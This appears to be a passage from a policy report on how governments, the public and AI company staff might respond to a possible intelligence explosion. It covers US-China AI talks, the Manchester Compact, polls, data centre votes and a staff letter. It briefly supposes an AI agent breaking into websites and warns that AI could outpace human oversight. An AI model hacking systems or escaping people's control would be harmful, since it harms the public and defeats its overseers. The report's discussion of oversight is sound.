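| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | United States and China | Keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons |
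| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | Set up the channel and hold another round of talks |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | Keep people involved in major military decisions, according to Bessent |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 22 leaders, mostly from small and medium-sized powers | Nothing binding |
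| Manchester Compact, proposed in November 2026 | Britain | Nothing yet, although Britain has promised to publish proposed standards |

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on the incident channel and dialogue at their September summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical apart from the American term "super intelligence". The statements commit the two countries to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents, but they don't define an incident. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements don't explain who would staff the channel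 or what would happen after an alert.

The channel may not cover an intelligence explosion. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Unusually fast research would not fit either description. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. The governments could add a confirmed doubling of research speed to the list of reasons for a call, which would at least let one explain the news before the other heard it from spies.

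The November dialogue was supposed to settle some of these details. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the agenda included shared definitions of major risks, deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. By early December there was no clear public confirmation that it had taken place.

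Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement could reduce the risk of AI starting a war by mistake, but it places no limits on AI research.

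The two countries seem unlikely to reach a stricter agreement. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Chan considers an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two presidents will have another chance to talk at the G20 meeting in Florida in December.

Other countries have proposed going further. On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That convening role is the closest any of these documents comes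 to an international trigger for responding to an intelligence explosion.

But the appeal doesn't set the thresholds or specify what the states should do once they meet. If companies took "deployment" to mean public release, the testing would also miss models used only in their own research. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the document is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to produce an explosion, have therefore promised nothing under it. Smaller countries could still develop verification tools and train inspectors whom both rivals might accept.

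Britain made its own proposal on 30 November. Its AI Security Institute had warned, though with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain has promised to publish proposed international standards before the Florida meeting and to offer its institute's expertise to other countries.

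The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan notes that the compact is still only a British proposal and does not aim to stop AI development. It would need the support of both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, says that few people know what form the compact will take and that Burnham will probably avoid any major move in Florida and start private talks instead.

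Burnham hopes to finish the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. If a company had fully automated its research on the day he spoke, then on the 17-month path progress would be at almost three times its starting pace when the leaders met, and would reach ten times about five months later. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit before acting, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Governments could use the year before the summit to agree on who would call an emergency meeting, what evidence each country would bring and how quickly inspectors could start work.

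## What can the public and AI company staff do?

People outside government can put pressure on legislators and AI companies, but most of their methods take months or years. The staff of frontier AI developers can act within days, because their employers can't yet do the research without them.

The times in this table are rough estimates from past campaigns.

| Method | What it could change | Time needed |
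|---|---|---|
| Voting | Who writes the laws | Up to two years, then months to pass a bill |
| Contacting legislators | Whether a bill gets a hearing | Weeks to months |
| Protests and open letters | Which problems leaders have to address | Weeks for attention, often years for a law |
| Local rules on data centres | Where and when companies add computing power | Months for a rule, years for an effect on AI |
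| Citizens' assemblies | Which risks and costs a government treats as acceptable | A year or more |
| Pressure from customers and investors | Contract terms, disclosure, spending | Days for a share sale, up to a year for contracts and shareholder votes |
| Collective action by staff | Whether a company goes ahead with a project | Days to months |

Many forms of public action would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun. In November 2016, an Irish citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people began to discuss abortion, and voters lifted the constitutional ban 18 months later, in May 2018. In June 1982, about a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons, but the treaty to destroy medium-range missiles came five years later. A citizens' assembly on AI would be more useful before an explosion began. It could consider how long people would be willing to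 wait for new cures in return for a lower risk of extinction, which is a question of values that no economic model can settle.

Customers could refuse to renew contracts unless a developer let outside evaluators publish their findings. This would work poorly against a company that kept its best models for its own research. Boycotting one developer also sends money to its rivals. Investors who bought shares for fast growth may not want a slowdown.

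### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but the size of the majority depends on the question. AP-NORC asked only about speed in the poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Respondents had to choose between caution and speed in the polls reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gives no percentages for its results.

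| Poll | Sample | Choice or subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Pace and competition with China | Slow down but don't stop, and develop AI faster than China |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |
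| Axios Harris, 2025 | US public | Getting AI right even if progress is slower, or moving fast despite mistakes | 77%, 23% |

Fox News gave staying ahead of China as the reason for speed, and only two in ten people chose that option. Yet in the CBS poll, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China. People can want both a slowdown and a lead over China, and only a forced choice shows which they would give up. But Fox's choice was not neutral either, since few people object to being careful. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports a 2023 survey of 1,118 Americans that presented the China argument in five ways. A majority rejected it every time, though the think tank that commissioned the survey favours stricter rules.

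In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

None of these questions included the downsides of slowing down. Support for a three-month halt might fall sharply if respondents were told that it could lower share prices or delay cures for diseases.

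### Votes on data centres and bills in Congress

In November's midterm elections, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against the industry on all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, although other trackers give slightly different counts. More than 500 jurisdictions had already approved moratoriums or bans, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Democrats who campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.

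These votes are weak evidence of what people think about the pace of AI research. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes an alliance of conservative farmers and left-leaning environmentalists who worry about water, pollution and farmland. The wording of claims about polls matters too. Campaigners can cite the NBC exit poll reported in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, in which 56% of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but only 23% chose "crucial".

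Blocking new data centres would also do little to stop an explosion that ran on existing chips. Praveen Agrawal, a bank executive, says in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) that sites already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. Companies can move later projects to other states, and a promised halt on permits may not happen. Texas still issued some after its governor said it would stop. A state might achieve more by allowing a data centre on condition that its operator keeps records of large training runs and can halt them on a lawful order.

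Two bills in Congress go further. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026) opposes both but describes them in detail. The first would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a long list of protections. The second would forbid training or modifying any system that used at least 10²⁵ operations in training, about half the figure for GPT-4, until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Neither version of the second bill has had a hearing, and sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills when the new Congress meets in January.

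Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 54 senators and more than 250 representatives. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If President Trump vetoed a slowdown bill, its supporters would need 11 to 13 Republican senators and up to about 40 Republican representatives to override him. Voters who want the bill to pass could have the most influence by contacting Republicans who have not yet taken a position.

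### What staff can do

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They wanted their chief executive back and had an offer of jobs at Microsoft, so this is evidence that staff have power but not that they would use it to make a company more cautious. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced within about three months that it would not renew the contract. But Palantir later took over much of the work, and in 2025 Google dropped the ban on AI weapons that it had adopted after the protest.

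A person who resigns alone can speak more freely but can no longer see what the company does next, and the company can hire someone less worried. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from airing their concerns, as The Hill reported. California gave some staff legal protection 15 months later.

Automating AI research will weaken the staff's bargaining power. Today, a walkout by a few hundred researchers would stop much of a developer's progress. Once AI systems do nearly all the research, managers could continue with a small loyal team. Staff who would refuse to work on fully automated research would therefore need to organise before it arrives. Each could promise to stop work if, say, 300 colleagues did the same, so that nobody had to risk their job alone.

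### What followed the public warnings

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer did. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. That October, President Biden issued the reporting order that Trump later revoked. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about safety from such weak models. More than 50,000 people signed the institute's 2025 letter against superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but no ban followed.

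Then the companies themselves began to ask for help. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI would soon be able to build its own successors and that developers might have to slow down, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development*. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down but did not commit to slowing down itself. That same month, it stopped holding back its Mythos model.

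On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within a day, as Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By December, the closest thing to an official response was the dialogue and incident channel with China, but neither provides a way to pace development.

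The July break-in at Hugging Face had already raised public concern when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He asked companies to accept embedded evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and the United States to seek an agreement with China. Companies would need limited exemptions from antitrust law to cooperate, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Altman and Musk backed a slowdown. Trump rejected it within two days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

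Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published their paper on 28 September. *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that they wanted governments to see more of what happens inside AI companies, prepare for an intelligence explosion and develop ways to pause some AI research. Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord the next day, too soon for the paper to have been the main cause.

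Governments have mostly adopted the least demanding parts of what people asked for. Biden's order required reports rather than a pause, and the 2026 accord covered outside evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit. By early December, lawmakers in Washington and many states were drafting AI rules, but the companies' leaders still wanted the freedom to shape the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026).

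Politicians may respond more to elections than to letters. In 2025, Texas governor Greg Abbott called his state the "epicenter of AI development". As the public turned against data centres, he promised to stop new permits for them, but he still lost the election.

### The president's case against slowing down

Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that "whoever wins with AI wins". If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how others use AI. Trump sees AI leadership as a contest between the two countries and wants little regulation so that America stays ahead (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He also values the jobs and taxes that data centres bring. In an earlier CBS poll, more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to harm it.

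Trump also doubts the danger. Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he blames "negative forces" for predicting things he says won't happen. Predictions of disaster from new technology have often been wrong, and an intelligence explosion is far from certain. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports him saying that all the country needs is a smart president.

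The argument about China is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone. It is much weaker against better reporting or building the means to verify a joint slowdown, since neither would shrink the US lead much. Trump has accepted some steps of this kind. After meeting Xi in November, he said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). A smart president would still need evidence of a kind that no law yet requires the companies to report.

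### Are the companies' warnings self-serving?

Some of Trump's allies call the executives' warnings self-serving. A company that describes its product as dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and rules that only rich companies can afford to follow may keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation for its own benefit.

Many people with less to gain have given the same warning, which is the best reply to the charge that it is self-serving. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has since been one of the industry's loudest critics. According to akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures (2026), 267 of the staff letter's 1,134 original signatories were anonymous, so they gained no publicity from signing. But many employees own shares in their companies, and the letter asked the government to act without committing the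 signatories to anything.

A warning is more credible when the company giving it makes a sacrifice, such as delaying a model or admitting evaluators who can publish unwelcome findings. A proposal that protects a company from lawsuits deserves more suspicion. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute welcomes evaluators but says in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) that governments must not give developers a "liability shield" in return. A company's motives also matter less when outsiders can check its claims, as METR did with Anthropic's claim about its research speed.

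### Have repeated warnings worn out the public?

The little evidence available suggests that public attention to AI is growing. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Among voters under 30, worry rose by 13 points. But people may have become more worried because of jobs or their own experience of AI, and the poll predates all the warnings of 2026.

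Comparing other polls can mislead when their questions and samples differ. In 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In 2026, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. These figures don't establish that concern fell, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose slowing it down, perhaps because of China.

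It is even harder to tell whether warnings change what governments do. Between July and November 2026, the staff letter, Amodei's essay, the break-in, the talks with China and an election campaign overlapped, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. None of the warnings has yet proved a false alarm about an intelligence explosion, so the studies of tornado warnings remain the nearest evidence on how people would react to such a false alarm. Pollsters could learn more by asking the same people the same question before and after the next warning, and by including a specific delay and its downsides in the question.
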